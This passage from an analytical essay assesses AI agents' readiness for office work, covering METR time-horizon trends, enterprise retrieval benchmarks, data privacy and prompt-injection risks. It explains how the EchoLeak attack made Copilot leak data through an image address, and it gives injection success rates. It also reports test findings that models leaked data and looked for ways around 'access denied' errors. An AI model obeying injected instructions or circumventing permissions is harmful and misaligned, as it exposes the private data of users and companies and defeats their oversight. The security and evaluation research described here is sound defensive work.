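METR had revised the pace by then. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a version introduced in 2026 keeps the original method but uses a larger set of tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, up from about 3.3-fold a year. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. The reasoning is sound, since a company can multiply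 a small budget many times but can't keep doing so once that budget is most of the total.

The measurements are also noisy. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. With the lower figure, the average doubling time since GPT-4 is 5.6 months, and models reach tasks that take a working month in mid-2028. With the upper figure, it is 3.5 months, and they should have reached them in July 2026. The interval is so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tests gave little evidence of the limit of its ability. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that one task more or less could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few good programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do it.

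The times humans take to complete tasks are uncertain too, but METR averages the successful attempts at each task and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the variation between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

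A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it shifts a forecast date by only four to six months at recent rates. An error in the doubling time matters more, because it applies to every doubling still to come. ErnestScribbler pointed out that METR may have recruited stronger programmers for the harder tasks. This bias could cause such an error, and the public data can't rule it out.

### METR's November 2026 update

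*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest results, published on 20 November, from a set of tasks that now includes much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months. If it keeps doubling at this pace from 40 hours in November 2026, it will reach a working month in about July 2027.

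In April, Lee calculated that AI would be able to do week-long tasks in 2027 if the length of the tasks it could handle doubled every six or seven months. AI reached that length sooner, and the slowdown that some expected in 2026 hasn't appeared. However, METR mostly estimated how long its new tasks take humans instead of timing people, so the one-week figure is less reliable than the four-minute figure for GPT-4.

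Models did worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI that its own researchers could use, and the staff who scored the designs found none useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

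An office agent needs some of this judgment, for example to decide whether an angry customer wants a refund or an apology. METR has only a few such tasks and no doubling time for them. Anyone who gives a date for good judgment at work is therefore assuming that it improves at the same rate as programming.

The rate may also change if AI speeds up AI research. METR examined this separately at Anthropic between August and October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the result. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, but this estimate is very uncertain. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The index also uses only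 tasks that are easy to verify, and METR warned that it may exaggerate the real improvement. It would be rash to shorten the doubling time further on this evidence, or to assume that it will stay at 3.6 months.

### A constant chance of failure

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability, because an assistant that gets half its emails wrong is useless. He asked for figures at 95% or 99%.

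Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested a simple way to estimate them in 2025. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its chance of getting through t minutes is then

S(t) = e^(−λt)

where λ is the failure rate. This is the formula for radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. Setting S to one half gives λ = −ln 0.5 / H₅₀. Setting it to 0.8 and substituting for λ gives

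H₈₀ = H₅₀ × (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) ≈ 0.32 × H₅₀

The same steps give a 90% horizon that is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, and a 99% horizon that is 0.0145 times, or about one sixty-ninth of, the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could do tasks of nearly four hours with 80% reliability, but only ten-minute tasks with 99% reliability.

The model makes it easy to adjust a forecast date for higher reliability. Going from 50% to 80% reliability takes 1.6 doublings, and going from 50% to 99% takes 6.1.

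| Doubling time and starting point | Working month at 50% | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months, from 4 minutes in March 2023 | October 2029 | Autumn 2030 | Spring 2033 |
| 4.7 months, from 12 hours in February 2026 | August 2027 | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 3.6 months, from 40 hours in November 2026 | July 2027 | End of 2027 | Spring 2029 |

Aschenbrenner forecast that his AI remote worker would be able to complete several weeks' work by the end of 2027. If the faster trends continue, it looks plausible that a coding agent will do this by then with 50% or even 80% reliability.

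But METR's own 80% figures are lower than Ord's model predicts. The figures for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and those for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, Marcus gives the 50% figure, and the 80% figure comes from a METR chart that the writer and investor Ramez Naam describes in *The Real World vs the Graphs*.

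| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon measured by METR | Measured 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 h | 5 h 9 min | 4 h | 0.25 |

From o3 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled, while the 80% horizon rose by seven minutes. Mythos Preview seems to have closed much of the gap between the two, but it solved nearly every task in METR's set at the 50% level, so its 16-hour estimate is unreliable.

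A low ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon means that length alone is a poor guide to which tasks will fail. For example, an agent might lack a necessary skill for one task in five and be very good at the rest. Its 80% horizon would be about zero, even if its 50% horizon were 12 hours. A company using that agent would need to identify those tasks and not assign them to it, because shortening them wouldn't help. Agents might also fail early or not at all, because those that get through the early steps have understood the job. Errors in the human times could lower the ratio too, by flattening the fitted curve. METR's two numbers per model aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

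They also can't support a 99% horizon. For Opus 4.5, Ord's model gives about four minutes, while the logistic curve through METR's two points gives seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolations, not measurements, so the right-hand column of the table of dates deserves little trust. These horizons also don't show whether an agent that succeeds once at a task will succeed at it again.

The history of the 80% horizon also gives sceptics reason for caution, because a forecast on an exponential trend can be wrong by a factor of eight or nine and still be only months late. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that AI 2027's steepest line had the horizon at four hours by the end of that year. The commenter couldn't see how any model would be eight times better than GPT-5 by then. None was, and Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes.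 But Mythos Preview reached four hours a few months later.

### Do software trends carry over to office work?

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways in which METR's tasks differ from ordinary work. METR had acknowledged these differences and never claimed that its tasks were typical. A program scores every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require care with a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers.

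Some office work does resemble METR's tasks. In the invented complaint about missing invoices, the agent's change to the export code is a task of this kind, because a test shows whether it works. The reply to the customer is different because no program can score it, another person is involved, and the agent can't take it back.

AI may improve faster at work that can be checked automatically, because automatic checks make a model easier to train. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much.

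The best evidence on trends in AI performance comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed the tasks that the company's researchers gave them. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

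These figures allow a rough estimate of a time horizon. If each group of tasks is placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and a logistic curve passes through both points, OpenAI's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, which is slower than METR's latest rate but close to the average since GPT-4. The October horizon is still far shorter than METR's, which is a working week.

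The same curves, however, show little change in the 80% horizon, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. These estimates extrapolate to tasks much shorter than those in the two groups, and small changes in the percentages would shift them a lot. Naam also reached 16 minutes, using OpenAI's fuller figures and allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. For Google, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes, based on a chart that Google DeepMind published with a new Gemini model. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

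Naam compares these figures with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many tests. Five points on the index correspond to about one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At that rate, the current models' horizons would be 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100. Naam concludes that METR's chart is badly misleading about AI's current abilities and their growth.

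The first half of that is convincing, though the gap may be smaller than 33-fold. METR's hours are those of a skilled programmer who is new to the task, and Naam acknowledges that an expert on the particular system might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own experts, this difference could explain a factor of ten, leaving a gap of only about threefold. The 33-fold figure also relies on an extrapolated horizon of nearly nine hours. The gap is 15-fold if the comparison uses the four hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview.

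Naam's claim about growth is harder to assess. According to Faisal, Naam found that the gap had roughly tripled since June. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows only 2.2-fold in the four months to October, so METR's measured trend could not have tripled the gap even if OpenAI's internal horizon had not grown at all. Some of the widening must come from the extrapolated line, which rose faster than METR's. Researchers also probably give agents vaguer and more awkward jobs as the agents improve, so the success rate understates the progress, which may have widened the gap too.

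Faisal reports that OpenAI conceded, in the week of METR's update, that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees assign than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original set.

The date depends less on the size of the gap than on whether the gap is growing. A constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, which at 3.6 months each is a delay of a year and a half. The gap between the rough OpenAI horizons above is growing. If they kept to their pace, the 50% horizon would reach a working month in about May 2029, while the 80% horizon would not reach it until after 2040. Seven months of data can't support a forecast that far ahead, but the contrast shows how much the date depends on the reliability the job requires.

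OpenAI's tasks are still mostly research and programming. Its breakdown by type of work comes closest to evidence about office work, and software doesn't have the highest success rate in it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for August to October 2026 of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Within technical work, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

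If office communication lagged far behind programming, the gap should have appeared in these rates, but OpenAI's agents did better at communication than at most of their coding. The rates don't adjust for task length, though, and communication tasks may be shorter. A mistake in a message is also easier to overlook than a program that crashes, and TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can need substantial correction.

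## Can models find the right company records and keep them private?

Aschenbrenner's comparison of GPT-4 to a new employee assumes that a company can give a model the context it lacks. By late 2026 the best models can use a million tokens of text well and search a company's systems for more, but they still often choose the wrong record when several are similar. The access that makes an assistant useful also lets it reveal private data to an employee who shouldn't see it or to an outsider who sends the assistant a malicious email.

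### Putting the records in the context window

A company can place its records directly in the context window or have the harness retrieve the relevant ones. The first option was impractical when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, because even its largest version held only 32,000 tokens. OpenAI's developer documentation, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a million.

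That is still small compared with a company's records. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) gives the example of 10,000 documents at about 100 tokens each, which already comes to a million tokens. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) simulates a single technology company with about 500,000 documents, more than half of them from Slack. Filling the window is also expensive. At OpenAI's standard price of $10 per million input tokens, it costs about $9 for GPT-6 Astra, and an agent resends its context at every step. Few companies would pay anything close to that to look up one invoice, although providers charge separate rates for text the model has already processed.

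Models have become much better at using the text in their context window. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a model has to find one of eight near-identical items in a long text, such as the fourth of eight poems on the same topic, as CodingFleet explains. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model scored 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks that require more than finding an item are harder. On GraphWalks, where the model follows links through a network described in its context, the score of Anthropic's Mythos 5 fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, according to Agentpedia.

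Length may not be the main cause of such losses. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested five small open models by surrounding a fact with either neutral text or statements in the same format. With neutral text, four of the five models answered 97–100% of questions correctly at 4,000 tokens, and one of them did so at 32,000. Across 126,473 trials, the share of attention a model gave to the fact explained 35–58% of the variation in how well it predicted the right answer, while length explained 2–8%.

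These models are tiny compared with GPT-6 Astra, so their numbers don't apply to it. But company records are full of this kind of competition. Sun and colleagues measured how closely each document resembles its ten nearest neighbours, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. The average was 0.83 in both their simulated company and the records of Onyx, the software company where most of them work, compared with 0.69 in a collection of web pages. A firm that puts its whole Slack history into the context window surrounds the right message with many that look like it.

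### Searching for them instead

Sun and colleagues wrote 500 questions about their simulated company and compared three ways of searching. Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the question. Vector search turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The third method was an agent that searched the files repeatedly for up to ten minutes. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers for all three methods.

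| | Keyword search | Vector search | Searching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all questions | 68.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Share of the required facts in the answers | 56.0% | 42.9% | 61.1% |
| Share of the required documents found | 68.4% | 46.0% | 55.8% |
| Correct when the question and the document use different words | 44.8% | 32.8% | 42.4% |
| Correct when documents contradict each other | 90% | 60% | 80% |
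| Correct when the answer needs every relevant document | 40% | 40% | 35% |
| Correct when the records don't contain the answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The older search method gave correct answers most often, even on questions designed to favour vector search. Sun and colleagues suspect that the software behind vector search handles project codenames and internal jargon poorly because it was trained on public text.

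Most errors seem to come from the search. On simple questions, keyword search found 77.7% of the required documents and GPT-5.4 answered 79.4% correctly. On questions worded differently from the document, keyword search found 43.2% and GPT-5.4 answered 44.8% correctly. The model usually answered correctly when the search found the document. Both keyword and vector search found a smaller share of the required documents as the collection grew from 5,000 to 512,000 documents, so a product will look better in a demonstration on one team's files than in use across the whole company.

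The questions that need every relevant document are the most worrying. An employee who asks which customers the company has promised to refund may get four names out of seven, with no sign that the list is incomplete. The same thing happens when a tool cuts off a long list of results, as in WorkBench's simulated office. The last three rows of the table each rest on only 20 questions, though, and a language model wrote the documents and graded the answers, so the perfect scores for missing information are encouraging but don't prove much.

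On some tests, models do much better when they can search again after reading their first results. Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRAG*, describe a Microsoft harness that lets a model search, open documents and look for passages inside them. With it, a model answered 92% of the questions in FinanceBench, a test based on companies' financial filings, which is within two percentage points of the result when a model is given the right evidence directly. Zhang, Garg and colleagues at Google (2026), in *SynthCorp*, generated databases and documents for seven fictional businesses. Models that retrieved one document were 9 to 17 percentage points more accurate than models that saw only the structure of the database, and repeated searching added another 12 to 20 points.

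*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of how much the software around a model matters compared with the strength of the model itself. The researchers generated a fictional financial-technology company with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls, spread across simulated versions of Salesforce, Slack and other products. One question was what percentage of the customers in each size class have an urgent ticket still open. The researchers ran the same models in two software harnesses, only one of which let the model write and run code.

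| Model | Correct without code, out of 27 | Correct with code, out of 27 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 24 | +16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 8 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

This result supports Aschenbrenner's argument about unhobbling. A better harness took GPT-5.6 Sol from near-total failure to a score close to the best, without any change to the model. That gain is far larger than the six percentage points GPT-4 got from retrying its formatting errors. But weaker models gained much less or nothing, because a model has to be able to write the right script. Each model tried each question only once.

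*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in the same harness, giving each the same two search tools for a simulated company's Salesforce records. In the business-to-business version, GPT-4o, roughly a GPT-4-class model, succeeded at 31% of the database tasks and 22% of the tasks that required reading text. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at 58% and 35%. An old model in a simple harness is therefore limited by both the model and the harness, and improving the harness removes only one of those limits.

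### The right data and the wrong calculation

After finding the data, an agent often still has to reconcile differences in how it is recorded. For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, and the software company Hasura interviewed six companies that were building agents to answer questions about their data. The researchers turned the companies' complaints into the Data Agent Benchmark, which has 104 questions, 17 datasets and four kinds of database, with each question requiring at least two databases. The same book may have the identifier "bid_123" in one database and "bref_123" in another, and a contract's value may appear as "1.5M" in one row and in words in the next.

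The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, answered 57% of the questions correctly on one attempt and 70% correctly at least once in five attempts. No agent solved the questions about patents. *The Data Agent Benchmark*, a promotional page from PromptQL, which was involved in the study, says the best model fails 62% of the time, but that figure is from an earlier version of the benchmark with 54 questions. Because the questions changed, the two results don't show a trend.

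Only 11% of the wrong answers came from choosing the wrong data. Another 31% came from a bad plan, such as averaging a set of averages, and 57% from faulty execution of a good one. For example, in a cancer dataset, an agent searched for the word "MALE", so it also counted every "FEMALE". GPT-5 sorted the errors into these groups, and a human reviewer completely agreed with it on only 20 of 30 cases, so the shares are rough. A second AI judge also found that choosing the wrong data was much less common than the other two errors.

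Ma and colleagues also removed the descriptions of the databases and the hints about their quirks. GPT-5.5's score fell from 57% to 55%, and no agent lost more than five percentage points. This is some evidence against the view that agents mostly lack onboarding, because a new analyst would receive similar written notes in the first week. The agents could work out much of the missing information by inspecting the databases. Agents given hints sometimes applied one to an unrelated question and discarded a correct answer.

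### Which version does the company rely on?

The agents in the Berkeley test rarely chose the wrong data, partly because the answer was usually in one obvious place. Real companies keep old copies of their data. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a coffee shop starts recording customers' milk choices on its third day of business, which leaves an old sales table that is no longer updated beside the new one. A week later, a memo introduces a new policy on staff drinks, which the sales table lists at $0. An agent that picks the old table or misses the memo will produce a wrong figure from real data. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) adds cases in which a chart shows one value and someone later corrects it in a message.

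OpenAI's company knowledge feature for ChatGPT runs several searches, filters by date and ranks sources by recency and quality. That should work for a question such as "What did we decide about next year's goals?", but it works less well when the newest document isn't the valid one.

Gruenbaum and colleagues tested such cases with eight questions whose answers depend on a fact that no document states. In one, the agent has to work out the service credit the company owes a customer called Dovewood Analytics. The contract record lists the credit as zero. On a recorded call, however, a salesperson promised five percentage points for every month of the contract in which the customer had opened an urgent ticket, up to 15%. Four months qualify, which would give 20%, so the cap applies and the right answer is 15%. To reach it, the agent has to look for evidence beyond the contract record, find the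 promise among 23 calls and count the months with urgent tickets.

Claude Fable 5.1 was correct on 18 of 24 attempts in its better harness, and GPT-6 Astra was correct on 13. Claude Sonnet 5 was correct on 6, although it had correctly answered 25 of the 27 questions with stated rules. Running code didn't help this time. Because there were so few attempts, the 95% interval for Fable's success rate is wide, from 55% to 88%.

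The agents did worst when several records looked equally good. One question asks which of several renewal offers a customer had signed. Each offer's price has an expiry date, and only one offer was still valid on the day of signing. Another question asks which engineer has the most open work on the product roadmap, but the company has both an old roadmap and a current one. Twelve agents made 72 attempts at these two questions, and only one attempt was correct. Fable and Astra made fewer tool calls on these questions than on any others and never said they were unsure. They stopped once they found a plausible record, and a user would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

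*Argo-Bench* (2026) points out that for many of the most valuable tasks, the answer may not be in the company's data. A test with a fixed answer can't easily cover knowledge that exists only in someone's head, such as which customer needs a phone call before a price rise. An employee would ask a colleague, but agents have been poor at asking. When Huang and colleagues made models get the details of a task from a simulated user, the best success rate fell from about 58% to 35%. In 9 of 20 failures they examined, Gemini 2.5 Pro had not collected all the information it needed. Those results are from 2025, and newer models may ask better questions.

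### Permission to read and permission to tell

Most workplace assistants, like ChatGPT's company knowledge feature, inherit the access of the person using them. OpenAI also lets administrators restrict which groups may connect which apps. Neither measure helps when the permissions themselves are too loose. Suppose a manager once saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder that the whole company can open, and nobody found it for years because nobody knew where to look. An employee who now asks an assistant what people in the team earn may get the answer, with a citation, without the assistant breaking any access rule. A company has to find such folders and restrict access to them before it connects an assistant, and better models won't remove the need to do so.

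The user's permissions also don't determine who may see the answer. In the invented case of the missing invoices, the support agent can read every customer's account because the support staff can, but its reply goes to one customer. The model therefore has to leave out anything that customer shouldn't see.

Huang and colleagues tested whether models would refuse requests for other customers' personal details, internal figures and confidential procedures, as they should. With ordinary instructions, none of the nine models refused more than 3% of these requests. After the researchers added explicit confidentiality rules, GPT-4o refused 34% and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 24%. In longer conversations with these rules, the rates fell to 27% and 21%.

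The rules' frequent failures are a bigger problem than the harm they did to models' performance on ordinary tasks, which the researchers stress. Some models did get worse, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell from 39% to 33% on two kinds of customer-facing task, but in single exchanges most models lost less than one percentage point or improved slightly. A firm shouldn't rely on the rules to protect one customer's data from another. It can have the harness search only the records of the customer who wrote in, so that the model has no other customer's data to reveal. This won't protect internal information that the agent needs, such as the largest discount it may offer.

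Newer models are less likely to send data or messages they shouldn't, though the evidence comes from a different test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions meant to provoke mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol sent data where it shouldn't have in 14.1% of the relevant tests, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 4.3%. Instructions about when to ask the user for approval reduced Sol's rate to 8.8% but left Astra's almost unchanged, at 4.5%. Without those instructions, the rate of unauthorised messages to outsiders was 12.9% for Sol and 1.7% for Astra.

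OpenAI also tested what models do when they hit a barrier such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would normally stop some of these attempts. Still, even 19% is high for an assistant that works among other people's files, which is a good reason to enforce permissions in the file system rather than in the prompt.

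### How one email can leak a company's files

Prompt injection lets an attacker misuse an assistant's access by putting instructions in text the assistant reads. The danger is greatest when the assistant reads text from outsiders, can open private data and can send information out. An attacker can then email instructions that make the assistant copy private files into an outgoing message or web request. The attacker needs no password, because the assistant is already logged in as an employee.

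In 2025 the security company Aim Security showed that this worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, through a flaw it called EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attacker sending an employee an email with hidden instructions. Later the employee asks Copilot about something else. Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with the company's documents, follows the instructions, and adds to its answer an image whose web address contains private data. When the employee's software tries to load the image, it sends the data to the attacker, without the employee having to click on anything.

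The attack didn't need Copilot to have a tool for sending email, because displaying an image was enough to leak data. It also got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions, its filter for removing outside links, and its browser rules about which sites could supply images.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no attack on a customer. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail. In that attack, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company could not have seen it leave.

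Developers now train models to ignore instructions in the material they read, often by having another AI attack them repeatedly. They also scan incoming text, restrict the sites and addresses an assistant can contact, and have it ask the user to approve risky actions. When OpenAI launched company knowledge, ChatGPT couldn't search the web while the feature was on, which removed one way for private data to leak. OpenAI said it planned to remove this limitation.

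### How often do the attacks still work?

The most useful figures come from the security company Gray Swan, which collects attacks through public competitions. Its researchers ran one with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, and they reported it together in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra contains 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. The Anthropic figures below come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and the OpenAI figures come from the company's system card.

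| Model | Attack succeeds on one attempt | At least one success in 15 attempts | Who published the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark | not given | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 8.5% | OpenAI |

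The two companies reported different results for GPT-5.6 Sol, so their tests were not identical, and Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% aren't directly comparable. Each company's own comparison still shows a large improvement from one model to the next. Anthropic says its later Mythos 5.1 is more robust on the Gray Swan benchmark than any of its earlier models.

Attacks succeeded less often in the companies' own tests. When OpenAI's automated attacker hid instructions in outside content, it succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra and 3.77% of the time against Sol. The rate for Sol was about 0.05% when the attacker typed its instructions directly into the chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). An assistant that reads email faces hidden instructions. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in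 any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

That headline is too hopeful, because a set of known attacks can't show what someone will invent next and results vary widely with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and within 200 attempts the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Opus 4.6 is from February 2026 and newer models do much better, but a company should look for a test that resembles its own use.

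The number of attempts matters because email is nearly free to send. On an older Gray Swan test, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. If attempts were independent, those rates would be 38% and 99%, so evidently attacks succeed quickly in some situations and never in others. An attacker who finds a situation where they succeed quickly can use it against every company with the same assistant.

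OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, so a careful company will also limit the damage a successful attack could do. The firm with the missing invoices could let its agent read only the records of the customer who wrote in and reply only to the address in that customer's account. Someone who hid an instruction in a complaint would then get little more than their own invoices. However, if the agent can also search the firm's tickets and code, it might still paste those into its reply.

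## How often do agents complete office tasks correctly?

The best agents of 2026 almost always succeed at short, clearly worded office tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 98% of the tasks in WorkBench, the simulated office where researchers had tested GPT-4 two years earlier. It did much worse on longer jobs, completing about half of the tasks in a more complex simulated business and 22% of a set of professional assignments. It fully solved only 3% of another set of knowledge-work tasks.

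### GPT-4 as an office agent

Styles and colleagues tested GPT-4 itself in early 2024, so WorkBench directly measures what that model could do. The simulated office has five databases, which hold 300 calendar events, 500 emails, 500 records of website visits, 200 customer records and 300 project tasks. The researchers wrote 69 templates and generated ten test tasks from each, 690 in total.

In one task, the agent must check whether the website's page views fell by more than 10% in the past week, then book a meeting with Sam if they did or send Sam a reassuring email if they didn't. Tasks need up to 12 actions, and 18% need none (for example, a request to cancel the meetings on a day that has no meetings).

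A program grades each task by comparing the databases at the end with the one correct result, so the agent can take any route. It still passes if it tries to add a task to the "Front End" board, gets an error and then finds that the board is called "Front end". But it fails if it does everything required and also sends an unnecessary email.

GPT-4 completed 43% of the tasks. It made a wrong change to the databases on another 26% and failed without changing anything on the remaining 31%. It did best on calendar tasks (65%) and worst on customer record tasks (23%), and it completed 48% of email tasks.

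The 26% figure overstates the risk of serious mistakes. Judging by the rates for each type of task, about 40% of the side effects came from website analytics, where the only tool that changes anything draws a chart. A wrong chart is much less serious than a message to the wrong customer. The answer key was also too strict on 56 chart tasks, where a chart counted as wrong if it ran up to the current day instead of the last day with data, although the two charts look the same. GPT-4's side-effect rate was only 6% on email tasks, but it was 29% on tasks that combined several databases, in which an agent looks something up and then books a meeting or sends a message based on what it found.

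### Where the improvement came from

In June 2026, Styles and Miller ran 24 models on a corrected version of the benchmark, all in the same harness with typed tool calls. Fable 5 completed 97.7% of the tasks, almost 55 percentage points more than GPT-4 did in 2024, though not all of that gain is due to progress in AI.

| Model and set-up | Completion rate | What changed from the row above |
|---|---|---|
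| GPT-4, original benchmark | 43% | |
| GPT-4, with retries after formatting errors | 49% | The harness |
| GPT-4, with the same retries, corrected benchmark | 57% | The benchmark |
| GPT-4 Turbo, typed tool calls | 61.3% | The harness and, slightly, the model |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | The model |
| GPT-5 | 84.3% | The model |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | The model |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | The model |

The corrections raised GPT-4's score by eight points. Some fixed clear mistakes in the answer key. For example, the code that worked out who had the fewest overdue tasks left out everybody who had none. Another task was to push a meeting back by two hours, which would have broken the office's rule that no meeting ends after 6pm, and an agent that rightly refused was marked down. Other corrections made the tools easier to use. The new tool descriptions list the values that each field accepts, and a search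 of the project board can now return up to 200 tasks instead of five. So part of the gain came from better software, although Styles and Miller attribute all of it to a fairer test.

The original GPT-4 was not run with typed calls, so it is unknown how much typed calls alone would have helped it. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are the nearest substitutes. These results suggest that a GPT-4-class model with a decent harness completes between 57% and 69% of WorkBench tasks when the benchmark is fair.

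The rest of the rise, more than half of the total, is a difference between models in the same harness, so better software can't explain it. It amounts to 29 to 36 points, depending on which of the two substitutes is the starting point. A more elaborate harness might have raised GPT-4's score, though weaker models gained less from one in the simulated financial-technology company.

### Rarer failures, but mostly harmful ones

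Side effects fell from 26% of tasks with GPT-4 to 1.9% with Fable 5. An agent that handles 100 such tasks a day would make about 130 wrong changes in a five-day week at GPT-4's rate and about ten at Fable 5's. This drop probably matters more to a company than the rise in task completion.

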